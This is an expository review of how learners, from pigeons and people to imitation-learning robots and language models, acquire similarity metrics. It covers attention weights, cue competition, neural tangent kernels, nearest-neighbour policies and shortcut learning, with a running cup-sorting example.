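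With a learning rate of 0.5, the combined changes from all three cups raise attention to colour to 0.73 and lower attention to size to 0.39. Before this update, the output for the small blue cup was −0.02, a slight preference for the left shelf because two of the three demonstrations used that shelf. With the new attention strengths and the same associations, the output is +0.08, a preference for the right shelf.

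ALCOVE can stretch or shrink the space only along its given dimensions. If cups go on the right whenever their size plus their blueness exceeds some total, the boundary is diagonal, and no pair of attention strengths can align the space with it. Kruschke considers this limit a strength of the model, because people also tend to take longer to learn diagonal boundaries. Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) found that people learned categories more easily when fewer dimensions were relevant. A later replication recorded people's errors in each block, and ALCOVE fitted them better than three rival models did.

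Diagonal boundaries may be hard to learn for another reason. Taylor and colleagues describe a theory in which people have one system for rules they can put into words, usually about a single feature, and a slower one that links responses to regions of the space. Under this theory, a diagonal boundary would be hard because people have to learn it with the slower system, regardless of attention. But animals without language also often sort by one dominant dimension, so sorting this way doesn't show that a learner has a verbal rule.

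Attention in ALCOVE also shifts late in learning. In one simulation, most examples followed a rule on one dimension, and two exceptions appeared four times as often as the other examples. At first the network did better on the exceptions, because it was mostly learning associations and learned them fastest for frequent examples. Once it moved attention away from the irrelevant dimension, it did better on the examples that followed the rule. Kruschke offered this as a demonstration, without human data for comparison.

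Most imitators are networks trained by standard backpropagation, which also adjusts connections to reduce error but has no separate attention strength for each dimension. *Human Category Learning* compared such a network with new data from people and found that the network did not attend selectively to dimensions as people did. Each unit in the first layer of a standard network adds up all the inputs with adjustable weights, so in the cup example a unit can respond to size plus blueness as readily as to size alone. A robot might therefore learn a diagonal rule that no person watching the demonstrations would consider.

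### Carrying attention over to a new problem

If learners acquire attention weights, the weights should affect what they learn next. Psychologists test this by changing the problem after an animal or person has solved it. Suppose the learner first sorts red and blue squares and circles by colour. The second problem uses green and yellow triangles and crosses. Colour is still the relevant dimension in an intradimensional shift, while shape becomes relevant in an extradimensional shift. The stimuli are new in both cases, so remembering the old answers doesn't help.

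Learners generally master the intradimensional shift faster than the extradimensional one, as expected if attention carries over from the first problem. In ALCOVE, the learner must form new associations for the second problem, but attention to colour is already high.

Geoffrey Hall proposed another explanation in 1991. In the first problem, the two colours lead to different outcomes, while the two shapes each lead to the same mixture of outcomes. Animals may come to treat stimuli with the same consequences as more alike (acquired equivalence) and stimuli with different consequences as less alike (acquired distinctiveness). Honey and Hall had demonstrated this kind of learning in rats in 1989. After two sounds had both signalled food, pairing one with a shock made rats more afraid of the other than of a sound that had not signalled food.

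If equivalence spread from the old shapes to new ones, an extradimensional shift would be hard even without any change in attention. Hall admitted that this explanation was very tentative. Whichever account is right, the consequences of earlier situations have changed how the learner measures similarity. If a robot learns this way and has always put mugs and bowls in the same cupboard, it may extend a new rule about mugs to bowls, though a person who looked only at their shapes would not.

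### Where the pigeons looked

The psychologist John Pearce and colleagues (2008) designed an experiment to separate attention from acquired equivalence. Pigeons saw two small squares side by side, one filled with a plain colour and the other with a pattern. For one group, the colour signalled whether food would come and the pattern was irrelevant. The reverse was true for the other group.

Both groups then faced the same new problem, which used familiar colours and patterns in a new arrangement. One pair of squares now brought food, but a second pair that differed only in pattern did not, and neither did a third that differed only in colour. Birds that had needed patterns in the first stage stopped pecking at the second pair sooner than birds that had ignored patterns. Acquired equivalence could not easily explain this, because the two patterns the birds now had to tell apart had both signalled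 food in the first stage, which should have made them harder to distinguish.

Training had changed the birds' attention to patterns but not to colours. Birds that had ignored colour stopped pecking at the third pair just as quickly as birds that had relied on it.

Pearce and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the pattern printed in black on top of the colour, in a single square. This time, the two groups learned to reject the wrong pattern equally fast. The researchers concluded that birds that didn't need the patterns in the earlier experiment had learned to look away from them, which they could not do in the new one without also looking away from the colour.

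The second experiment found no difference where the first had found one, which is weaker evidence than finding a difference. Still, it shows that a low attention weight can result from what reaches the eye. This explanation would not account for Nosofsky's results as easily. In the trials used to test the model, each semicircle appeared for only 150 milliseconds and was about one degree wide, so people could hardly look at its size without also looking at its angle.

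Later training can teach an imitator to give a dimension more weight, but only if its input includes that dimension. A network that receives the whole camera image but gives size a low weight can raise that weight when trained on new demonstrations. If an engineer crops the image so tightly that every cup fills the frame, the recordings may contain no information about size.

### When one cue prevents learning about another

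The presence of one feature can also reduce how much a learner learns about another. Ivan Pavlov found an effect now called overshadowing: when a strong and a weak stimulus together signalled food, dogs might learn little about the weak one, although they learned about it easily when it appeared alone. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin reported a related effect called blocking. He first taught rats that a noise signalled a shock, then added a light to the noise, with the same shock afterwards. When the light later came on by itself, these rats showed hardly any fear, whereas rats trained only with the noise and light together had learned to fear it.

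A rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 accounts for both effects. Each cue has a strength V, and after each trial the strength of every cue that was present changes by

ΔV = a · (outcome − total strength of all cues present),

where a depends on how noticeable the cue is. Let the outcome be 1 when the shock or food comes and 0 when it does not. In Kamin's experiment, the noise already has a strength of 1 when the light first appears. The error is 1 − 1 = 0, so the light gains nothing. If the noise and light start together with a at 0.4 for the noise and 0.1 for the light, their total strength rises to 1 and they share it in proportion, with 0.8 for the noise and 0.2 for the light.

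The rule also helps to explain Jenkins and Harrison's results with pigeons. The birds that always heard the tone could predict food from either the tone or the lit disc, and the disc is probably more noticeable to a pecking bird. The other birds saw the disc both with and without food. Each unrewarded period reduced the disc's strength, so nearly all the strength went to the tone.

Blocking and overshadowing could instead come from attention, if animals stop attending to a cue that adds nothing to what they already know. In a 1968 experiment by Wagner and colleagues, one group of animals always got food after the cue combination AX and never after BX. The other group got food after half the presentations of each combination. Cue X came with food half the time for both groups, but the first group later responded to it much less. Competition explains this because A comes to predict food in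 place of X. On the attention account, animals in the first group learned to ignore X.

Pearce and colleagues repeated this experiment with a colour as X because their pigeons had seemed unable to stop attending to colours. The first group again responded less to X, so at least in this case, competition between cues to predict the outcome probably produced the effect without attention contributing.

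Behaviour cloning also learns from prediction errors, so similar competition should arise. Suppose a robot has practised with cups of one size until it sorts them correctly by colour. Its engineer then adds demonstrations in which all the blue cups are large and all the red ones small. The robot already predicts the right shelf, so its loss is close to zero and it learns almost nothing about size. If the engineer instead trains it on such demonstrations from the start, both colour and size influence its choices, and the one the network learns more easily has more influence. An imitator can acquire a shortcut this way. The remedy that worked for pigeons also works here, which is to include demonstrations that break the pairing of colour and size, so that relying on the wrong feature produces errors.

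### Stretching the space at a boundary

An attention weight stretches a whole dimension evenly, but learning categories can also stretch one part of it. *Categorical Perception* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2021) reviews the evidence in people. In 1957, Liberman and colleagues made a series of artificial speech sounds that changed in equal steps from "ba" to "da". American listeners heard an abrupt change from one to the other partway along. They were also better at distinguishing a "ba" from a "da" than two versions of "ba" that differed by the same physical amount. Researchers have since found this effect, called categorical perception, for musical intervals, colours and familiar faces, and in other animals.

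Some of the stretching of perceived differences must be learned, because speakers of different languages are good at distinguishing different sounds. Goldstone (1994) produced it in the laboratory by teaching people to sort squares by size or brightness. They became better at telling squares apart on the dimension they had used, especially near the boundary between the categories. In other experiments, however, members of the same category came to look more alike without members of different categories coming to look more different.

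Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain the stretching as an efficient use of limited precision. In their theory, a noisy classifier's coding cost is half the average of

F_cat(x) / F_code(x).

The numerator, F_cat, measures how quickly the probabilities of the categories change near stimulus x, and is large at a boundary between categories. The denominator measures how sensitive the network's internal response is to small changes in x. Suppose F_cat is 9 near the boundary and 1 elsewhere, and the network has 8 units of sensitivity to divide between the two regions. Dividing them equally gives ratios that sum to 9/4 + 1/4 = 2.5. Putting six units at the boundary and two elsewhere gives 9/6 + 1/2 = 2, the lowest possible sum. The classifier should therefore be more sensitive to small differences where they could change the category than elsewhere.

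Researchers have tested artificial networks much as Liberman tested listeners. They trained networks to recognize handwritten digits, to tell cats from dogs, and to sort photographs into many categories. They made series of images that changed gradually from one category to another and measured the distance between the network's responses to neighbouring images. After training, these distances were largest near the boundary between categories. The effect was stronger in deeper layers (those further from the input) and could be absent in the first layer. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, showed less of the effect than layers in which every unit receives every input.

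If a robot is trained this way to sort cups by size, with the boundary at 9 centimetres, the last layers of its network could therefore represent cups of 8.9 and 9.1 centimetres as far apart and cups of 12 and 13 centimetres as close together. In the first layer, the 12 and 13 centimetre cups could still be further apart than the other pair. An engineer measuring how similar two situations are in the network has to choose a layer first, and that choice can reverse which pair comes out as more similar.

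## Where an imitator's similarity metric comes from

Some imitators store their demonstrations and look up the nearest ones each time they act. Their programmers write the similarity metric explicitly, so nobody has to choose which layer to measure.

### Averaging the nearest demonstrations

Pari, Shafiullah and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Representation Learning for Visual Imitation*, introduced an imitator of this kind called VINN, short for "visual imitation through nearest neighbors". A neural network called an encoder turns each camera image into an embedding. When the robot has to act, VINN embeds the current image, finds the k demonstrated images with the nearest embeddings, and averages the actions that went with them. If e is the current embedding, and eᵢ and aᵢ are the embedding and action of neighbour i, the robot's action is

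a = Σ exp(−‖e − eᵢ‖) · aᵢ / Σ exp(−‖e − eᵢ‖),

where both sums run over the k neighbours and ‖e − eᵢ‖ is the Euclidean distance.

VINN weights each neighbour by Shepard's exponential law, with the unit of distance fixed at one. Shepard fitted that unit to the subject's behaviour, but in VINN its effect depends on the scale of the embedding. With two neighbours at distances of 1 and 2, the nearer one gets 73% of the weight. If the encoder's outputs were twice as large, the distances would be 2 and 4, and the nearer neighbour would get 88%.

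Dividing by the total weight makes a bigger difference. Neighbours at distances of 11 and 12 also get 73% and 27% of the weight, although Shepard's curve is almost at zero at those distances. VINN therefore acts just as decisively far from its demonstrations as close to them. Nosofsky's model of choice has the same property. A VINN robot that has seen only cups would handle a vase like the cups with the nearest embeddings.

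The encoder determines which embeddings are near each other. Pari and colleagues started with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained it further on the demonstration images, without the actions, using BYOL. This method alters each image in two ways and trains the network to give both versions similar embeddings, so the choice of alterations affects the metric. Altering the colours, for example, would teach the encoder to place a red cup near a blue one. VINN assumes that images with similar embeddings call for similar actions, which would be false if a robot using this encoder had to sort cups by colour.

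Using 71 demonstrations, a robot running VINN opened the demonstrated kitchen cabinet doors in 80% of attempts and doors in new scenes in 40%, compared with 53% and 3% for the best alternatives. VINN's advantage depended on having little data. On two other tasks, judged by how closely predicted actions matched recorded ones, ordinary behaviour cloning that started from the ImageNet network did about as well as VINN once it had the full sets of several hundred demonstrations.

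### Using the differences

Averaging recorded actions can fail even when the neighbours are good. If one recorded action goes to the left shelf and another to the right, their average goes to a point between the shelves. An average also cannot fall outside the range of the actions it combines. Suppose a gripper opened to 8.5 centimetres for an 8-centimetre cup and to 10.5 centimetres for a 10-centimetre cup. Any average of the two openings is at most 10.5 centimetres, which is too narrow for an 11-centimetre cup.

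Pfeifer, Pronovost and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-Aware Retrieval Policies for Imitation Learning*, address this with a method called DARP. It retrieves the nearest demonstrations and gives a trained network the situation and action from each one, along with a difference vector, which lists how the demonstrated situation differs from the current one. The network proposes an action for each demonstration, and DARP averages the proposals. In the gripper example, the network could learn to open the gripper one centimetre wider for each extra centimetre of cup width.

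The difference vectors may help because a new situation can differ from its neighbours by a familiar amount. An 11-centimetre cup may be larger than any in the demonstrations, but the cups in the demonstrations often differ by one centimetre. Pfeifer and colleagues examined six cases in which behaviour cloning failed and DARP succeeded. Where the two methods diverged, the situation was less likely than 99% of those in training, but its differences from its neighbours were within the usual range. This evidence is only suggestive, since it comes from six cases in two tasks.

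The paper also argues that averaging over neighbours makes the policy smoother. A network trained by behaviour cloning can fit two neighbouring demonstrations exactly and still behave erratically between them. One remedy is to penalise the network for giving neighbouring situations different actions, with an adjustable penalty strength λ. The paper's proof splits a policy into components and gives each a number μ between 0 and 2, which is larger the more the component varies between neighbours. The penalty multiplies each component by 1/(1 + λμ), while averaging multiplies it by 1 − μ.

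With λ at 1, these factors are nearly equal for slow variation (0.91 for the penalty and 0.90 for averaging when μ is 0.1), but they differ for faster variation. When μ is 2, the penalty shrinks the component to a third, while averaging flips its sign without shrinking it. μ is 2 when every situation calls for the opposite action to its neighbours, which could happen if a robot had to sort by colour but found neighbours by size. Averaging over neighbours therefore helps only if the metric is already reasonably good.

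The proof also covers a simpler method without difference vectors. DARP's network can recover the current situation exactly from a neighbour's situation and the difference between the two, so it could in principle compute any policy, smooth or not. The experiments are better evidence for DARP than the proof is.

Pfeifer and colleagues report that DARP improves on behaviour cloning by 15–46%. These figures appear to be roughly percentage points of success, since the relative gains in their tables are larger. In simulation, success rose from 54% to 85% at closing a drawer, and from 38% to 76% at inserting a needle-like tool into a ring using camera images. A real robot screwed a leg into a table top in 92% of 50 trials, up from 44%. VINN's kind of averaging did worse than behaviour cloning on three of four simulated walking and hopping robots, while DARP did better on all four. DARP performed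 poorly when given random neighbours, so its results depend on the metric as well as the network.

### Fitting the metric to the actions

DARP needs a trained network and takes its metric as given. *Training-free Behavior Cloning* (Adang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead fits the metric to the demonstrations and uses no trained policy network. In one version of the method, Behavior Predictive Control (BPC), a linear formula predicts the next few actions from the robot's recent observations and actions. Two such histories count as near if the formula predicts similar actions for them, even if the camera images look different.

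This does not settle the case of the small blue cup. With only the two original demonstrations, and both features on the same scale, the fitted formula gives colour and size equal weight, so the small blue cup is equally distant from the two demonstrated cups.

After retrieving the nearest histories, BPC looks for weights that combine them into the robot's current history, then applies the same weights to the actions that followed. The weights sum to one but can be negative. For the 11-centimetre cup, weights of −0.5 on the 8-centimetre cup and 1.5 on the 10-centimetre cup reproduce its size, since −4 + 15 = 11. Applied to the gripper openings, they give −4.25 + 15.75 = 11.5 centimetres, which fits the cup. Large positive and negative weights can magnify errors, so BPC penalizes them. Finally, it adds a correction from another linear formula, fitted on randomly generated features.

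"Training-free" is a slight exaggeration, because BPC still has to fit the metric and the correction. For tasks with a real robot arm, this fitting took between 30 seconds and two minutes, compared with 20 hours of further training for π0.5, a large pretrained robot model. BPC was nearly as good as π0.5 at putting a bag of coffee beans on a drawer (36 successes in 40 against 39) and at putting a sponge inside one (38 against 40). It was much better at moving a bag from one plate to the other (34 against 8), mainly because it used the recent past, while π0.5 had no record of which plate the bag had come from.

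Over eight simulated tasks, BPC succeeded 73% of the time on average, compared with 77% for π0.5 and 52% for DARP. Replacing the fitted metric with plain distance between the inputs lowered BPC's average to 65%. Most of that drop came from two tasks, stacking three blocks and handling a mug. On several others, plain distance did just as well. Removing the reconstruction of the recent history lowered success slightly more than removing the fitted metric did, and removing the correction lowered it far more, to 42%. How an imitator uses its neighbours can therefore matter more than how it chooses them, at least when a pretrained encoder has already produced a usable embedding.

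### One training step on a linear model

A behaviour-cloning network has a similarity metric even though it does not keep its demonstrations or look up neighbours. We can see this metric by training the network on one input and checking how its output changes on another.

The simplest case is a linear model, f(x) = w·φ(x). Here φ(x) is a list of features of the input, w is a list of adjustable weights, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results. Let a positive output mean the right shelf and a negative one the left. Suppose the model trains on a single demonstration x with target t, using gradient descent, which changes each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. For half the squared error, one step changes the weights by

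η · (t − f(x)) · φ(x),

where η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The output for another input x′ is w·φ(x′), so it changes by

η · (t − f(x)) · φ(x)·φ(x′).

The learning rate and the error are the same for every test input x′. Only φ(x)·φ(x′) depends on x′, so it determines how much of what is learned from x carries over to each new input.

Suppose an engineer codes blue as +1 and red as −1, and large as +1 and small as −1. The similarity of the large blue cup to the small blue one is (1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = 0, so training the model on the first has no effect on the second. If the engineer codes colour as +2 and −2 instead, the similarity is 4 − 1 = 3, and training the model to put the large blue cup on the right also pushes the small blue one towards the right. Doubling the scale of a feature quadruples its contribution, because both of the values being multiplied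 double.

This scaling decides what the model does after training too. Suppose the weights start at zero and training continues until the model gives exactly +1 for the large blue cup and −1 for the small red one. If colour has scale c and size has scale s, the output for the small blue cup is

(c² − s²) / (c² + s²).

With equal scales, the output is zero, which is a tie. Doubling the colour scale raises the output to 0.6, so the cup goes on the right shelf. An engineer could change the scales by accident, since recording sizes in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies the contribution of size by 100.

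The product φ(x)·φ(x′) is the same calculation as the overlap Ghirlanda and Enquist proposed for animals, with features in place of receptors. So it can also be larger for a more intense version of the trained input than for the trained input itself.

### The kernel of a neural network

A neural network has no fixed list of features to put into this formula, but its gradient can play the same role. The gradient of the output at x, written ∇f(x), records how much the output would change with a small change in each of the network's weights. The similarity of two inputs is then

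K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′),

which researchers call the neural tangent kernel. It is large when the weight changes that would raise the output for one input would also raise it for the other. For a linear model the gradient is just φ(x), so this formula includes the earlier one.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, uses the kernel to describe how training on one example changes a model's probabilities on another. For a language model, x is the text so far and the output y is the next token, meaning a word or piece of a word. After one training step on x, the log probability of y at another input x′ changes by

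Δ log π(y|x′) ≈ −η · A · K(x′, x) · G.

G is the prediction gap, the difference between the model's probabilities at x and the demonstrated answer. If the model gives the right-hand shelf a probability of 30% and the left-hand shelf 70%, and the demonstration shows the right-hand shelf, the gap is −0.7 for "right" and +0.7 for "left". The gap shrinks towards zero as the model learns the demonstration, like the error in Rescorla and Wagner's rule.

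K transfers the correction from x to x′. K is a table with an entry for every pair of outputs, because training on one answer can change the scores of others.

The normalization A converts changes in the model's scores into changes in log probability. In the simplest case, a correction to the score for "right" at x changes only the score for "right" at x′, and the same holds for "left". Both changes are proportional to a single number κ. If the probability of "right" at x′ is 50%, its log probability rises by 0.7ηκ. If the probability is already 90%, the rise is only 0.14ηκ, because there is less room for it to increase. A demonstration can therefore change the log probabilities in two new situations by different amounts, even when both are equally similar to it.

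Each token in a language model's answer has its own gap and its own kernel, because the preceding text grows with every token. The effect on the whole answer is the sum of the effects on its tokens.

### How long the kernel stays the same

Ren's formula describes one small training step. Using the kernel at the start to predict the result of a whole round of fine-tuning also requires that the outputs change approximately linearly with the weights and that the gradients stay nearly the same throughout.

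In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023) tested both conditions on RoBERTa-base, a fairly small language model, using 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 examples of each class. They presented each task as a blank to fill, for example by adding "It was" after a review and letting the model choose between "great" and "terrible". On 12 of the tasks, a classifier built from the initial kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the accuracy of fine-tuning. Eight of those 12 also met the two conditions. The researchers chose the thresholds by hand, so the exact count means little.

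The kernel worked best when the fill-in-the-blank prompt made the task resemble what the model had learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text. On some tasks, the kernel fell as much as 16 points behind fine-tuning without such a prompt but only 3 points behind with one. At sorting questions by type, it scored 56% against 80% for fine-tuning with 16 examples per class. The prompt for that task was just a colon, which barely indicates what to do. Malladi and colleagues suggest that a model that can already nearly do a task needs to change only a little, while an unsuitable prompt forces the model, and therefore its kernel, to change more.

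The training algorithm also affects the similarity metric. Most language models learn with Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Early in training, Adam behaves much as if it used only the sign of each number in the gradient. The effect on x of training on x′ then depends on ∇f(x)·sign(∇f(x′)), which can differ from the effect on x′ of training on x. If the gradients are (3, 1) at x and (1, 1) at x′, training on x′ affects x with a strength of 4, but training on x affects x′ with a strength of only 2. A network can therefore generalize more in one direction than in the other, as Tversky argued people do when they judge similarity. Under this rule, doubling the scale of a feature in a linear model only doubles its contribution.

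Results from newer and larger models give some reason to trust the initial kernel. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the kernel while fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B to classify the sentiment of financial texts. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The kernel's size changed, but its cosine similarity to the initial kernel, which ignores size, stayed above 0.99.

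The nearest demonstration can change during fine-tuning even when the cosine between the initial and final kernels is 0.99. Suppose an input has a kernel value of 10 with one demonstration and 9 with another, and fine-tuning swaps these values. The second demonstration is now the nearest, but the cosine between the two pairs of values is 180/181, or 0.994. Under the paper's bound, at a cosine of 0.99, the part of each update that the initial kernel misses could also be as large as 14% of the product of the learning rate, the kernel's size and the size of the prediction errors.

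The initial kernel is still useful in practice. Wang and colleagues used an approximation of it to select general training examples that should help with specialized tasks in medicine, finance, law and psychology. Adding these examples to a small specialized set improved Llama3's average score by 8.7 points, compared with 0.8 for the specialized examples alone. Some of that gain came from having more data, since randomly chosen general examples also helped, but those selected with the kernel helped more.

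### What pretraining contributes

If fine-tuning leaves the kernel largely unchanged, most of the metric must come from the network's design and, above all, from pretraining. A robot policy built on a pretrained model tends to group some cups together before anyone demonstrates where they go.

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested which of a language model's existing groupings affect what it learns next. They took a relation the model already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer an arbitrary new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. Then they fine-tuned the model on some of the places, teaching it, for example, that the emblem of Paris in an invented novel is a crab. The training never mentioned continents. If the model then answered "crab" for Munich, it had generalized by continent.

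The experiment covered 70 relations and 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, so they differed only in how they generalized. Six of the relations grouped the same 300 towns by region, official language, latitude, longitude, elevation or population, so a model could have several groupings available for one town.

Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could identify the correct group. A linear probe is a simple classifier that adds up a network's internal activations with adjustable weights. It succeeds if the network represents places so that, for example, the European ones lie on one side of a flat boundary. Within each model, the probe's accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 with generalization after fine-tuning. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled for how well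 the model could recall the relation, how many answers and training examples the relation had, and how often its subjects appeared in a large collection of text.

Recall, the ability to state a fact, predicted generalization less well. The correlation was 0.63 to 0.74, and it fell to 0.40 to 0.58 after controlling for the probe's accuracy. A model may therefore correctly say whether a cup is fragile but fail to use fragility when generalizing from packing demonstrations.

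The linear model may explain why a linear probe might predict generalization. In that model, a training step on Paris affects Munich in proportion to the similarity of their features. If European places share a strong direction in the embedding, the label "crab" spreads from Paris to other European places. Mehri and Schütze did not measure the kernel or alter the representations to see whether generalization changed, so this explanation is only inferred from a correlation.

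The models' mistakes also give it some support. When a model gave Munich the label for Asia, for example, the researchers checked whether the probe had also ranked Asia highly for Munich. They split errors that fit several explanations among those explanations. The probe's top three answers then accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the errors were shuffled among subjects. The model's own top three answers to the original question accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% when shuffled. The probe explains more errors than recall does, but most remain unexplained.

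### Asking a model what is similar

Kernels and probes require access to a network's weights or activations, which companies often keep private. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) recommend studying such models with psychologists' methods. The researcher asks the model to rate the similarity of many pairs of things, then uses multidimensional scaling to turn the ratings into a map, as Shepard did with confusions. GPT-3's similarity ratings for pairs of musical tones fell as the interval grew but rose again at an octave, as people's ratings do. GPT-4's ratings of colours produced a map shaped like a colour wheel. These models had learned mostly from text, so a metric for sounds and colours can come from what people write about them.

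Numbers are a good test of the method because a string of digits can be either a quantity or a piece of text. As quantities, 199 and 200 are almost the same, while 100 and 200 are far apart. As text, 100 and 200 differ by one character, and 199 and 200 differ by three. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, asked six language models to rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999, a million comparisons for each model. They compared the ratings with two distances. One counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string of digits into the other. The other is

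1 − exp(−|log x − log y|),

which is Shepard's exponential curve applied to a logarithmic scale. For positive numbers it comes to one minus the smaller number divided by the larger, so 100 and 200 are 0.5 apart, and so are 400 and 800.

Together, the two distances explained 73% of the variance in the ratings on average. The numerical distance alone explained 61%, and the text distance alone explained 21%. Labelling the digits as integers or strings, in programming notation, changed the balance between the two components but removed neither. With the integer label, the numerical distance explained 65% and the text distance 16%. With the string label, they explained 41% and 31%. The models therefore had a mixed metric that depended partly on context.

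The researchers also trained two linear probes on the activations of the smallest model, Llama-3.1-8b, one to predict the numerical distance between two numbers and the other to predict the text distance. The first probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.92 with the numerical distance, and the second's had a correlation of 0.65 with the text distance. Each probe's predictions also had a weaker correlation with the other distance, so the activations contained information about both distances but didn't fully separate them.

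Marjieh and colleagues tested whether this mixture affects decisions by giving the models a practical choice. A person needs a compound at a concentration of 785 parts per million and has test tubes at 685 and 791. The second is closer in value, but the first shares more digits with 785. Llama-3.1-8b chose the wrong tube in 37% of such cases, and in 47% when the numbers had five digits. The larger Llama-3.1-70b was wrong in 11% and 19% of cases, and GPT-4o in 0.02% and 0.4%. The study did not cover models that reason at length before answering, which may make fewer of these mistakes.

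The ratings did not predict which models would make mistakes. GPT-4o's ratings were much more text-like than Llama-3.1-70b's, with text distance alone explaining 36% of the variance for GPT-4o and 11% for Llama. Yet GPT-4o almost never chose the wrong tube, and Llama often did. GPT-4o may adapt more to context. The original question did not specify whether the digits were quantities or text, while "parts per million" makes clear that they are quantities. Labelling the digits as integers also removed the pattern of text-like blocks from GPT-4o's ratings.

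Ratings have other limits as evidence of a model's metric. Ku and colleagues point out that Tversky's objections to treating similarity as a distance apply to AI models as well as to people. The number study averaged each pair's ratings over both orders, so its maps could not show asymmetries like those Adam's sign-based kernel can produce. An engineer who wants to know how a robot will sort cups can ask its model to rate their similarity, but needs to check the ratings against choices in which colour and size call for different shelves.

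## When imitators respond to the wrong features

A robot that sorts cups by size when its owner sorts by colour has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the demonstrated action but is not the reason for it. As long as every blue cup is large, the mistake has no visible effect. A robot that relies on a shortcut can therefore pass the usual checks during training and make errors only when it is in use.

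### A brake light that predicts braking

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. Both networks reach a low loss, but only the one with the covered dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

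Suppose the camera records ten frames a second, the driver brakes for two seconds in every twenty, and the brake light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking one frame earlier. Out of every 200 frames, the light disagrees with the driver's action in only two, the first frame of braking and the first frame after it. "Brake if the light is on" is therefore right 99% of the time. But when the policy drives, the light is off at the start, so the policy never brakes and the light never comes on.

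To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's input in two simulated control tasks and three Atari games. Every policy had almost no error on demonstrations held back from training. But the policies given the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the policy given the previous action predicted the held-back demonstrations better but played worse.

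The paper also cites an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2019) on driving in a realistic video game. A policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the demonstrations better than one that did not, but it covered 46% less distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. *BPP* (2026) describes misleading correlations as the conventional explanation for such problems in policies that see past information. The misleading feature can also be something the action did not cause. In *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026), a simulated ant-like robot cannot sense its own heading and relies on a compass that the wind disturbs. Ordinary imitators steer into walls when the wind changes, while methods that leave out the compass still learn to navigate.

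The brake light resembles the cues that keep an animal from learning about others in blocking and overshadowing. Once a network predicts braking from the light, only two frames in 200 produce much error, so training does little to teach it about pedestrians. Kamin's rats did not cause the noise that warned them of a shock, so it remained a good predictor whatever they did, but the brake light depends on the driver's own actions and stops being useful as soon as the policy takes over.

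### Easy features and good predictors

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two reasons a network might use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

Researchers built artificial data in which each input was a list of 100 numbers that mixed two hidden features. The "core" feature indicated the right answer 90% of the time. The "shortcut" feature was no more reliable, but they made it more available by multiplying its contribution to the input. After training networks on this data, they tested each one on 900 combinations of the two features, including many in which the features disagreed, and compared its answers with an ideal classifier's.

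When both features were equally reliable, the networks relied more on the available one. When the available feature was amplified 64 times, they relied on it too much even though it was right only 85% of the time. The bias grew with the number of layers. In another experiment, one feature set the colour of a circle and the other set the colour of a square. A standard image network relied too much on the larger shape's colour, even when that colour was less reliable. This may help explain why image networks often respond to backgrounds, which usually fill more of a picture than the object.

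These results fit overshadowing only in part. In Rescorla and Wagner's rule, noticeability affects a cue's final strength only if the cue always occurs with another. If the cues appear separately on enough trials, noticeability affects only the speed of learning, and the final strengths depend on how well each cue predicts the outcome. The rule is linear, and Hermann and colleagues found that linear networks were relatively unbiased, but that adding a single layer of nonlinear units produced the bias. They also derived this difference from the neural tangent kernel, though only for very wide two-layer networks and with several approximations.

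A feature's availability can also depend on how predictive it is. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available to a network as the shortcut's correlation with the right answer increased.

### Camera angles that reveal the task

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied why these models generalize poorly despite training on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. In one simulated test, three models instructed to put a spoon on a towel picked up a Coke can instead, a task from a different part of the collection.

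Different teams recorded the datasets in the collection separately. Xing and colleagues compared 27 of them, using pretrained networks to measure how similar their images were. Images within a dataset varied far less than those in ordinary collections of photographs, and images from different datasets formed separate clusters. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 appeared in more than one dataset.

A simple model shows why this encourages shortcuts. Suppose two equally large datasets have no tasks or camera angles in common, and within each dataset the angle is unrelated to the task. Across the whole collection, the angle still reveals which dataset an episode came from, and so provides one bit of information about the task. Dividing this by the average entropy (a measure of variety) of the tasks and the angles gives a correlation of

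4 / (C + 4),

where C is the total entropy, in bits, of the tasks and angles within the two datasets. With one task and one angle in each dataset, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common angles in each, C is 8 and the correlation is 1/3. The angle still identifies the dataset, but this only narrows eight tasks down to four.

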